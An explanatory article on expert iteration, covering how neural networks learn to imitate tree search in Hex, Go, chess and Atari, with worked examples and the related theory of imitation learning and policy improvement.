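# Expert iteration and the distillation of tree search into neural network policies

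## Search, learned policies, and three ways to read a trained network

Expert iteration trains a neural network to make decisions by having it imitate a search, a slower program that works through possible continuations before choosing a move. Once the network can quickly approximate the search's answers, programmers use it to guide the search. The search then finds better moves, and the network trains on those. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method under that name in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on the board game Hex. In the same year, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero made a closely related method famous. Developers now train language models with variants of expert iteration.

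In expert iteration, the search is the *expert* and the network is the *apprentice*. After training, the apprentice often still plays well without the search, but how it does so is less clear. It may be choosing the moves the search would have chosen, following rules of thumb, or looking ahead internally, and these descriptions overlap.

### States, trees, policies and values

Take this position in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with X to move:

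```
X  O  .
O  .  .
X  .  .
```

The marks on the board and whose turn it is make up the *state*, which is everything that affects what can happen next. In chess, the state also includes information that the board doesn't show. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists whether the king and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

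X has five legal moves here. Each leads to a state in which O has four, and so on. These branching possibilities form the *game tree*. Five empty squares allow at most 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways of finishing the game, so a person with a pencil can solve the position by working back from the finished games, assuming each side picks its best move. The centre wins for X because it threatens to complete both diagonals and O can block only one. The bottom-right corner also wins, by threatening a diagonal and the bottom row. The two free edge squares lead to a draw. The top-right corner loses because it makes only one threat, which O blocks by taking the centre, thereby threatening both the middle row and the middle column.

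A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each available action in a given state. For example, choosing an empty square at random is a bad policy that gives each of X's moves a probability of 20%. A *value function* estimates the outcome from a given state. The outcome depends on how the players move afterwards, so Anthony and colleagues define value relative to a policy, as the average result of following it from that state. Suppose X takes the top-right corner and both sides then play at random. X wins half of those games, loses a third and draws the rest, so the move looks reasonable under random play, even though X always loses after it against correct play.

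Games like these, with no hidden information and no dice, also have an *optimal* value function, which gives the result from each state when both sides play perfectly. A player who had it would need to look only one move ahead, trying each legal move and picking the one that leads to the best value. Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, has a simple optimal value function, as Shannon pointed out, but nobody knows a simple one for chess or Go.

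Searching every continuation to the end of the game is infeasible. Shannon estimated that a chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives $10^{120}$ continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, puts chess at about 35 legal moves per position over 80 turns and Go at about 250 over 150, which gives around $10^{360}$ continuations for Go.

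### Cutting the tree down

A practical program must leave most of the tree unexplored, and Silver and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A value function reduces the depth of the search, because the program can stop after some number of moves and use the function's estimate instead of exploring the positions below. A policy reduces the breadth by letting the program focus on the moves it rates highly.

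Shannon had proposed a hand-made version of the first. His formula scored a chess position mainly by material (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. Scoring rules like this are called *heuristics*. They are based on features of the present situation and don't work out what follows. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Shannon warned that the formula is meaningless in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen, for example, the formula counts White as a queen ahead even if Black is about to recapture. His remedy was to calculate forward until the position was quiet and only then apply the formula.

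Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this division of labour into a general theory in the 1970s. In their heuristic search hypothesis, they proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by generating candidate solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test, using heuristics to limit the number of candidates. They observed that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches and that master-level play may rest on about 50,000 stored patterns, so they did not measure intelligence by the amount of search. On their account, a system with enough knowledge goes straight towards its goal and searches where its knowledge runs out.

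Expert iteration usually relies on *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which simulates possible futures one at a time and runs more simulations for promising moves. In AlphaGo's version, each simulation has four steps.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program walks down the part of the tree it has already built. At each branch it prefers moves with good results so far, and it adds a bonus for moves that the policy favours and that few simulations have tried.
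2. *Expansion.* When it reaches the edge of the tree it adds the new position, and the policy network assigns a probability to each move from there.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates the value of the new position with a value network, with a fast game played out to the end (a *rollout*), or with a blend of the two.
4. *Backup.* It carries the estimate back along the path, updating each move's average result and its *visit count*, the number of simulations in which the search tried that move.

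When the simulations run out (10,000 per move in Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments) the program plays the most visited move.

On the noughts-and-crosses board, with random rollouts, the first few simulations of the top-right corner would probably favour X slightly, because random play from there does. But as the tree grows, it includes O's replies, which the program selects for O's benefit. O's reply in the centre keeps producing good results for O, so the program simulates it more often and the corner's average for X falls. X's visits then shift to the two winning squares. The final visit counts are worth imitating because they reflect a calculation that no single evaluation contained.

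### Learning from the search

*Imitation learning* trains an apprentice on states paired with the expert's action in each. An MCTS expert can provide a target probability for each move instead of a single action, using the move's share of the search visits. The states come from *self-play*, in which a program plays both sides of the game, so the opponent improves along with the learner and nobody has to collect human games.

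Researchers usually report the resulting strength in *Elo*, a rating scale on which only differences matter. A player who leads by $D$ points has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ per game. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues equate a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning. By the formula, a 400-point gap means about ten wins in eleven games. A rating summarises results against a particular pool of opponents, so a highly rated player can still lose badly to a kind of opponent that the pool lacked.

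The benefit of the training is speed. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains *amortization* as spreading out the computation needed to solve many similar problems. The developer does the heavy computation once, in training, and later answers take little. In one of Amos's examples, a model of handwritten digits, a trained network needed 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. AlphaGo's value network approached the accuracy of rollouts by the program's strongest policy network, using 1/15,000 of the computation.

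The savings depend on the problems having something in common. According to Amos, models that predict a whole solution at once work best when solutions vary predictably from problem to problem and the range of problems is not too large. Where such models do poorly, Amos recommends "semi-amortized" models, which keep a solver running and use learning to assist it. AlphaGo resembles a semi-amortized model when its search is on, but when the search is off, the network has to choose moves by itself.

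### Compiled search, heuristics and look-ahead

The *raw network* is the apprentice used without an external search program. It chooses each move in one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

One description of that pass is *compiled search*, meaning that the network's outputs approximate the search's results, whatever happens inside the network. Shannon described the limiting case, a machine that looks up the correct move in a dictionary of all possible chess positions, roughly $10^{43}$ of them, and dismissed it as unfeasible. Such a machine would give the answers of an exhaustive search without searching. No real network comes near the capacity for this. The chess network that figures most in this literature, from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, has 109 million parameters. It must rely on regularities instead, and the other two readings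 concern what those regularities are.

On the *heuristics* reading, the network has learned many rules for recognizing patterns in the current position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from their geometry, without representing the capture that comes next. The paper contrasts this with *learned look-ahead*, in which the network internally represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one.

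Compiled search is a claim about outputs, while heuristics and look-ahead are claims about mechanism. A network can therefore be compiled search *and* a bundle of heuristics, or compiled search and look-ahead, or use all of these in different positions. Imagine three players who all take the centre as X in the position above. One has memorised a table of solved positions, one always takes the centre when it is free, and one works out O's replies. Each has given the answer of an exhaustive search, and the move does not reveal how. Now shift one O from the top edge to the bottom-right corner:

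```
X  .  .
O  .  .
X  .  O
```

The top-right corner, which lost before, now wins because it threatens the top row and a diagonal, while the centre only draws. This board exposes the player who always takes the centre, but not a fourth player who follows the rule "make two threats at once" and gets both boards right without considering any replies. Behavioural tests are good at exposing crude heuristics but much worse at distinguishing a good heuristic from look-ahead.

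Demonstrating look-ahead in a network also does not establish that the network answers as a search would. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network arrive at the winning move, but the final output is a different, usually quieter one. The signs of look-ahead in these puzzles were much the same as in puzzles the network solves.

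Each reading needs different evidence. The compiled search reading is better supported when the raw network agrees with the search on positions absent from its training, especially where long calculation overturns the obvious move. Playing strength alone is weaker evidence, because a network can play well without having imitated a tree search. One of AlphaGo's policy networks was trained this way, first on human games and then on wins and losses in self-play. Using no search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

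Heuristics become the better explanation when errors follow surface features, as when the network keeps choosing the customary move after a small change to the board has made it bad, or fails in rare positions where a normally sound rule breaks down. To show look-ahead, researchers have to find a representation of a future move inside the network and show, by altering it, that the present choice depends on it, since a network might contain such information without using it. Jenner and colleagues did this for Leela's network in positions chosen to be hard for simple heuristics, and they do not claim that it looks ahead everywhere. Their experiments traced one best line of play, whereas search in the full sense compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports some evidence of that comparison too.

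### Why the difference matters for risk

Many arguments about AI risk concern systems that compare possible futures and pick the one that scores best on some objective. Such a system can find a plan that nobody demonstrated and that could not have been predicted from its earlier behaviour. If the objective is slightly wrong, extra computation makes the system better at pursuing the wrong objective. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls this direct optimization, with MCTS as a standard example, and contrasts it with amortized optimization, where a network generalizes from past solutions. Millidge expects amortized systems to stay fairly close to the behaviour in their training data, which would make them easier to forecast and less prone to sudden jumps in ability. The main worry about amortized systems is that they will generalize badly.

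Expert iteration combines the two approaches, since it trains an amortized system on the output of a direct one. That already weakens the reassurance a little, because a network that faithfully copies a search with a bad objective will make the same bad choices, whatever mechanism it uses. The trained network could also be a *mesa-optimizer*, a model that itself runs an optimization process when in use. Millidge accepted that training an amortized system could produce one, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution is to solve the problem, but thought a powerful one would be hard to fit inside a single forward pass, which has a fixed length and no support for branching. Millidge added that larger networks or new architectures might change this assessment.

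This argument from architecture seems strong against deep search, since Leela's network has 15 layers, too few to run thousands of simulations one after another. It is much weaker against looking two or three moves ahead, which takes few sequential steps and which a network can do on many squares of the board in parallel.

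## How the training loop works in Hex and Go

Compiled search, heuristics and look-ahead are all things that training could produce in a network, so it helps to know exactly what expert iteration trains for. Anthony and colleagues set the method out as a short algorithm. In words:

```
1  apprentice[0] = some initial policy
2  expert[0]     = a search built around apprentice[0]
3  for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
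4      positions[i]  = a sample from apprentice[i-1]'s games against itself
5      data[i]       = each position, paired with expert[i-1]'s answer
6      apprentice[i] = a network trained on data[i]
7      expert[i]     = a search built around apprentice[i]
```

The initial policy on line 1 can be random. On line 4 the apprentice plays quick games without search, which are used only to generate positions. On line 5 the search analyses each position at length to produce the training targets. This step takes almost all the running time, but the positions don't depend on each other, so many machines can share the work. Line 6 is ordinary supervised learning. Line 7 puts the new network into the search program and involves no learning.

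How fast this loop improves depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice, and on how much of that gap the network can close by imitation. A search that is no better than the network produces data with nothing new to learn. If the network can't learn to reproduce the search's answers, line 7 rebuilds much the same expert as before.

This alternation dates back at least to Ronald Howard's *policy iteration* (1960), which estimates the value of each state under the current policy, switches to the action that looks best one step ahead, and repeats. Lagoudakis and Parr came closer to expert iteration in 2003. They ran many simulated games for each available action, labelled the best action as correct, and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier then played the next round of simulations. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call this a precursor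 of their method. Expert iteration replaces the shallow comparison of actions with a deep search.

### Why the apprentice chooses the positions

Line 4 could have taken positions from the expert's games instead. However, an apprentice that has only seen those games will eventually make a mistake that takes it to a position the expert would never have reached. It has no training for such positions, so it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

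Suppose the apprentice errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's positions, a task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Writing $J$ for total expected cost, $\hat\pi$ for the apprentice and $\pi^*$ for the expert, the guarantee is only

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the extra cost could reach 25, half the maximum. The bound is tight for some problems.

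Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), lets the apprentice act while the expert labels each state the apprentice reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The apprentice then trains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds the extra loss is about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on states the apprentices visit and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the extra loss in the example falls from 25 to about 0.5. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

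Anthony and colleagues also describe an "online" form of expert iteration that keeps the data from all earlier rounds. They point out that without the expert's improvement, this method would be DAgger, in which the expert never changes.

In 2014, Guo, Singh and colleagues had already used a fixed tree search as the teacher in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*. For most of their seven Atari games, the teacher simulated 10,000 trajectories before each action, which took seconds, while the network needed a ten-thousandth of a second. They trained one network on 800 of the teacher's games. They trained another on 200 of the teacher's games and then, in stages, on 600 that the network played while the teacher labelled the states, a special case of DAgger. The second network averaged 215 points in Breakout against 175 for the first, and 2,701 against 2,273 in Seaquest, but did no better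 in Space Invaders. When it always took its preferred action, it came close to the teacher in Breakout, scoring 380 against 406, but it stayed well behind in some other games, including Space Invaders, where it scored 692 against 2,354. The search never used these networks, so the teacher's play did not improve.

### Search and imitation in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, one trying to connect north to south and the other east to west. Exactly one of them succeeds, so there are no draws. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board, smaller than the usual tournament sizes.

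Their basic search chose which move to simulate next with the standard UCT formula (upper confidence bounds for trees):

$$\mathrm{UCT}(a)=\frac{r_a}{n_a}+c_b\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of simulations that have passed through position $s$, $n_a$ is the number of those that then tried move $a$, and $r_a$ is the total reward from those $n_a$ simulations. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is larger for moves with few trials, and the constant $c_b$ (0.25 in the plain search) sets its weight. Suppose a position has had 1,000 simulations and a win counts as 1. A move that won 60 of 100 trials scores 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67, while one that won 5 of 10 scores 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71. The search tries the second move next, because 10 trials are too few to judge it reliably.

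Once there is an apprentice, its policy $\hat\pi$ adds a bonus:

$$\mathrm{UCT}_{\text{P-NN}}(a)=\mathrm{UCT}(a)+w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n_a+1}$$

With $w=100$, the value that worked well in tuning, a move to which the network gives probability 0.3 has a bonus of 15 after one trial, 0.3 after 99 and 0.03 after 999. The average result can never exceed 1, so the choice of move depends mostly on the network at first and increasingly on the simulation results. The search can therefore move away from a bad recommendation by the network.

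The apprentice can learn from the search in two ways. A *chosen-move target* records only the most visited move $a^*$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{move}}=-\log \pi(a^*|s).$$

A *visit target* records how the search divided its simulations:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{visit}}=-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\log \pi(a|s).$$

If the search gave 5,100 simulations to one move and 4,900 to another, the chosen-move target assigns all the probability to the first, while the visit target assigns the two nearly equal probability. Visit targets therefore penalise the network less for confusing two good moves than for missing the only good one. They also rank the moves the search rejected, which is useful because the next search will use the network's probability for every move.

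Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each type of target, using 100,000 positions that the plain search had analysed. The two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, but the one trained on visit targets was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo, which corresponds to about 57% of the points in a match between them. How often a network predicts a search's moves is therefore an incomplete measure of how much it has learned from the search, because some wrong predictions weaken its play much more than others.

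The researchers then added three more batches of 100,000 positions, this time from the apprentice's own games, as in DAgger. This gained another 120 Elo. Using one forward pass per move, the resulting network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate. Two equal players would often produce a score like that, so the result shows that the network matched the search in strength, but not that it was stronger. It also doesn't show that the network chose the same moves as the search, since the networks from the first test had differed from the search on a large share of positions. The search was also fairly weak, since it evaluated positions by random rollouts.

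### The improved expert

Line 7, which puts the network into the search, made a much bigger difference. When Anthony and colleagues did this, the search won 97% of its games against the plain search, a lead of roughly 600 Elo. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but that slowdown is small compared with the gain. Doubling the plain search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%, or about 40 Elo.

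Anthony and colleagues also compared the full expert iteration loop with REINFORCE, which makes moves more likely after wins and less likely after losses, without any search. Both methods started from the same network. Over five training runs, expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger policies, with little variation between runs. The online form did better than the form that discards old data. They attribute the steadiness to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so is less likely to favor plans that work only against the current opponent.

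A longer run added a value network. Training it on the expert's games would have required more than 100,000 independent games, too many to generate, so the network learned from the results of the apprentice's games instead. It still strengthened the search, and stronger apprentices soon followed. Late in training, the apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds, even though the apprentices chose each move with a single forward pass and the experts used search.

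The final test was against MoHex, a series of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex contains a hand-made theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves, whereas the expert iteration program started with only the rules. Using 10,000 simulations per move, the expert iteration program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 with the same number of simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It also won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and its endgame solver, a setting in which MoHex was more than six times slower than its opponent. MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo stronger than this version on an 11×11 board, and Anthony and colleagues did not claim to have surpassed it.

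### AlphaGo Zero's version

DeepMind developed AlphaGo Zero independently, and its loop has the same parts. A single network $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, takes a Go position with its recent history and returns move probabilities $\mathbf p$ and a value $v$, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search uses the network's value as its estimate, without any rollouts.

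Inside the tree, the search picks the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average value of the positions reached after that move so far, and

$$U(s,a)=\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}\;\frac{c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)}{N(s,a)+1} .$$

The *prior* $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the move's visit count, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the visit counts of all the moves in the position, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. Researchers call this rule PUCT. In the Hex formula, the network's bonus is added to a separate exploration term that guarantees every move at least one trial. In PUCT, the prior multiplies the whole exploration term, so a good move with a prior near zero might never get a trial. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors of the current position during training games, with a weight of 25%.

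After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the search returns a probability for each move:

$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly move selection favours the most visited move. At $\tau=1$ each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. The program plays the first 30 moves of each training game at $\tau=1$, for variety, and then switches to a temperature near 0.

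When the game ends, each position receives a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then reduces the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term trains the value to predict the winner. The second is the *cross-entropy* between the search's probabilities and the network's, the same loss that Anthony and colleagues used for visit targets. The third, with $c=10^{-4}$, keeps the parameters small to make the network less likely to memorise its training data.

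### One position worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after 100 simulations their visit counts are 20, 70 and 10. The search now favors the second move, although the network favored the first. With $c_{\text{puct}}=1$, the bonuses $U$ are now about 0.29, 0.04 and 0.09, so the search keeps choosing the second move over the first only if its average value is more than 0.24 higher. To receive 70 visits, the second move must have led to clearly better positions.

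At $\tau=1$ the target is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The cross-entropy before training is

$$-(0.2\ln 0.6+0.7\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.175\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the network learned to output exactly 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the figure would fall to 0.802. It can't go lower, because 0.802 is the entropy of the target itself, a measure of how far the search spread its visits.

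The policy network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step changes a move's score in proportion to the target probability minus the network's current probability. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search produces targets of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The differences are −0.4, +0.4 and 0, so the step lowers the first score, raises the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. If the target were instead 1 for the move the search chose and 0 for the others, the differences would be −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, and training would keep raising the second move's probability until it reached 1.

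The next search from this position, or from one the network treats as similar, starts with a prior of about 0.7 on the second move. It uses fewer simulations to establish that the move is good and more to explore the positions that follow.

### The two Go runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero with three processes running in parallel: one played games, one trained the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, and one tested the results. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best, with both using search, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. Two equal players would produce such a score about one time in forty, so the test filtered out most false improvements. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the gain from each round as small, but there were many rounds.

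| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Network size | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in early 2017. In a separate tournament at five seconds per move, the program from the longer training run rated 5,185 Elo and Master rated 4,858. The network from that run rated 3,055 when playing without search.

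These matches don't isolate the effect of the loop. AlphaGo Lee differed from AlphaGo Zero in its network design as well as its training. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs using the same fixed set of games, residual blocks, which let information skip past layers, added over 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added around another 600. Master used the same learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-made input features. The 89–11 result therefore mostly shows that the loop could do without human help, given a long enough run.

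Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54% of positions against 49%), but when both were used with search, the self-taught player was ahead within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later than many subtler ideas, although human beginners learn them early. This may be because a ladder can depend on a stone far away, which makes local patterns a poor guide to it, but Silver and colleagues did not test that explanation.

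### The two designs compared

| | Hex program | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Training positions | mostly from the apprentice's games, one per game | from games played with search, all positions |
| Value target | results of the apprentice's games | results of the search-assisted player's games |
| Evaluation in the search | rollouts, later mixed with a value network | value network only |
| Starting point | plain tree search | random network |
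| Test before replacing the expert | none | more than 55% of 400 games |
| Network | 13 convolutional layers plus output layers | 39 or 79 layers plus output layers |

Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero also used about 100,000 times more computation in training, which explains several of the differences. DeepMind had enough computation to learn values from the expert's games and to test every new network over hundreds of games. Anthony and colleagues didn't, and they found that the tests weren't necessary in Hex.

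The difference in training positions matters most when interpreting a raw network, which plays without search. The Hex apprentice was trained on positions that it would reach by itself, while AlphaGo Zero's network was trained on positions reached with a search correcting its moves. The AlphaGo Zero approach suits a network that will always be used with search. But by the argument of Ross and colleagues, such a network may play worse alone than its agreement with the search would suggest, because its own mistakes lead to positions that the search would have avoided. The noise and the random opening moves should reduce this problem, since they add some weaker positions to the data.

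### AlphaZero, MuZero and search without a tree

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removes most of what was specific to Go. AlphaZero keeps the same loss but uses 800 simulations per move in training and no longer exploits the symmetries of the Go board. It also drops the 55% test, updating one network continually and using the latest version for every self-play game. Apart from the amount of noise, the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. It searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The method is general, but DeepMind trained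 a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

AlphaZero still needs the rules, because its search has to know which position follows each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

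$$s^0=h_\theta(\text{observations}),\qquad r^k,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf p^k,v^k=f_\theta(s^k).$$

The first function, $h$, turns what the program observes into an internal state. The second, $g$, takes an internal state and an imagined action and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third, $f$, gives a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero. Tree search runs over the internal states. These states don't have to resemble a board or a screen, because training only requires them to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and the search's move probabilities for up to five imagined steps.

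MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games it set new records for mean and median score, using 50 simulations per search. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also searches old games again with the latest network, so the apprentice doesn't keep learning from outdated search results.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much the search targets contributed in Ms. Pacman. They replaced the targets with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. In another test, MuZero improved quickly with only 6 simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's 8 actions, although more simulations gave better results. These experiments cover only one game, but they test the loop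 more cleanly than a match between programs that differ in many ways.

The expert doesn't have to build a tree either. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) returned to 9×9 Hex with a search that keeps no statistics for positions deeper than the first move. The search starts with a copy of the policy network, plays out short simulations, and adjusts the copy's final layers after each one, so that the copy temporarily specialises in the current game. The main network then learns from the resulting visit counts, as usual. With 800 simulations per move, the trained program beat MoHex 2.0, which used 10,000, by 375 games to 273.

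Anthony and colleagues also ran the loop with two experts other than the adaptive-policy search. One was an AlphaZero-style tree search, and the other ran simulations with a fixed policy, which makes the loop a form of ordinary policy iteration. Tree search produced the strongest raw networks and the fixed policy the weakest. The program trained with the fixed policy lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108. When all three searches used the same network, the differences were fairly small. On average, the adaptive policy was about 65 Elo stronger than the fixed policy, and tree search was about 20 Elo stronger than the adaptive policy. These differences compounded over many rounds because each apprentice learned from a slightly better or worse expert and then became part of the next expert. The gap between tree search and the adaptive policy may be partly due to tuning, since Anthony and colleagues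 later found that they had chosen a poor learning rate for the adaptive search.

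## Theory: why imitating search improves a policy, and where it must fall short

A theorem about policy iteration explains why experts as different as those in the Hex experiments can all improve a network, but real training runs only partly meet its conditions.

### The policy improvement theorem

Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the average result of playing move $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Suppose a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies this inequality in every state:

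$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$. The left-hand side is the value of using $\pi'$ for one move and then going back to $\pi$. If the inequality holds everywhere, then using $\pi'$ for the whole game is at least as good as using $\pi$, from any starting state. To see why, suppose the player makes one move with $\pi'$, which does no harm. The inequality also holds in the new state, so another move with $\pi'$ does no harm either, and so on to the end of the game. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, note that the guarantee requires the exact values of the current policy.

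The noughts-and-crosses position from the first section shows one round of policy improvement. X holds both left-hand corners, O holds the top and left edges, and X is to move. Let $\pi$ be random play by both sides, and count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. X's moves are then worth 0.83 (centre), 0.50 (bottom-right corner), 0.50 (bottom edge), 0.33 (right edge) and 0.17 (top-right corner). Random play averages 0.47, so switching to the centre is a large improvement. The values are still a poor guide to perfect play, because the bottom-right corner, which wins by force, has the same value as the bottom edge, which only draws with perfect play. Once the improved policy takes a win whenever one is available, the corner's value rises to 1.

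The theorem treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, but in self-play the opponent changes too. Exact policy iteration still reaches perfect play in any game of bounded length, because the first round corrects the last move, the second corrects the move before it, and so on back to the first move.

Search speeds this up by improving several moves at once. Oren and colleagues prove that, for a search that samples many lines of play in parallel, each extra move of depth gives a strictly better policy if the rules and values are exact. The exception is when the original policy already picks the highest-valued move in every position the search reaches.

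### What the visit counts optimize

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that the visit counts from AlphaGo Zero's search are approximately an improvement in this sense. This isn't obvious, because the search uses a hand-designed selection rule.

Let $k$ be the number of legal moves, $N$ the number of simulations so far, and $y(a)=(1+n_a)/(k+N)$ the share of visits that went to move $a$, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. The score that the selection rule maximizes then becomes

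$$q(a)+\lambda\,\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt N}{k+N},$$

where $q(a)$ is the search's estimate of the move's value and $\pi(a)$ is the network's probability. A move with a small share has a high score, so the search visits it, which raises its share and lowers its score. Over many simulations this pushes the scores together. If they all reach a common value $\alpha$, the shares must be

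$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi(a)}{\alpha-q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the shares add up to 1. These are also the probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_a y(a)\,q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The left-hand term is the average value of the new policy. The KL divergence penalizes moving away from the network's policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Frankston and Howard (2026) give a short derivation in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. The slope of this objective with respect to $y(a)$ is the move's score, and all the slopes must be equal at the maximum.

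Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but the search values A at 0 and B at 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the condition on $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{0.08}{\alpha}+\frac{0.02}{\alpha-0.5}=1,$$

which gives $\alpha\approx0.524$. (The other root, 0.076, would make B's share negative.) The target is therefore about 0.15 for A and 0.85 for B, and the average value rises from 0.10 to 0.42. If $c=1$, this value of $\lambda$ corresponds to about 96 simulations. As simulations accumulate, $\lambda$ shrinks and the target relies less on the network's opinion:

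| Simulations | $\lambda$ | Target for A | Target for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 96 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
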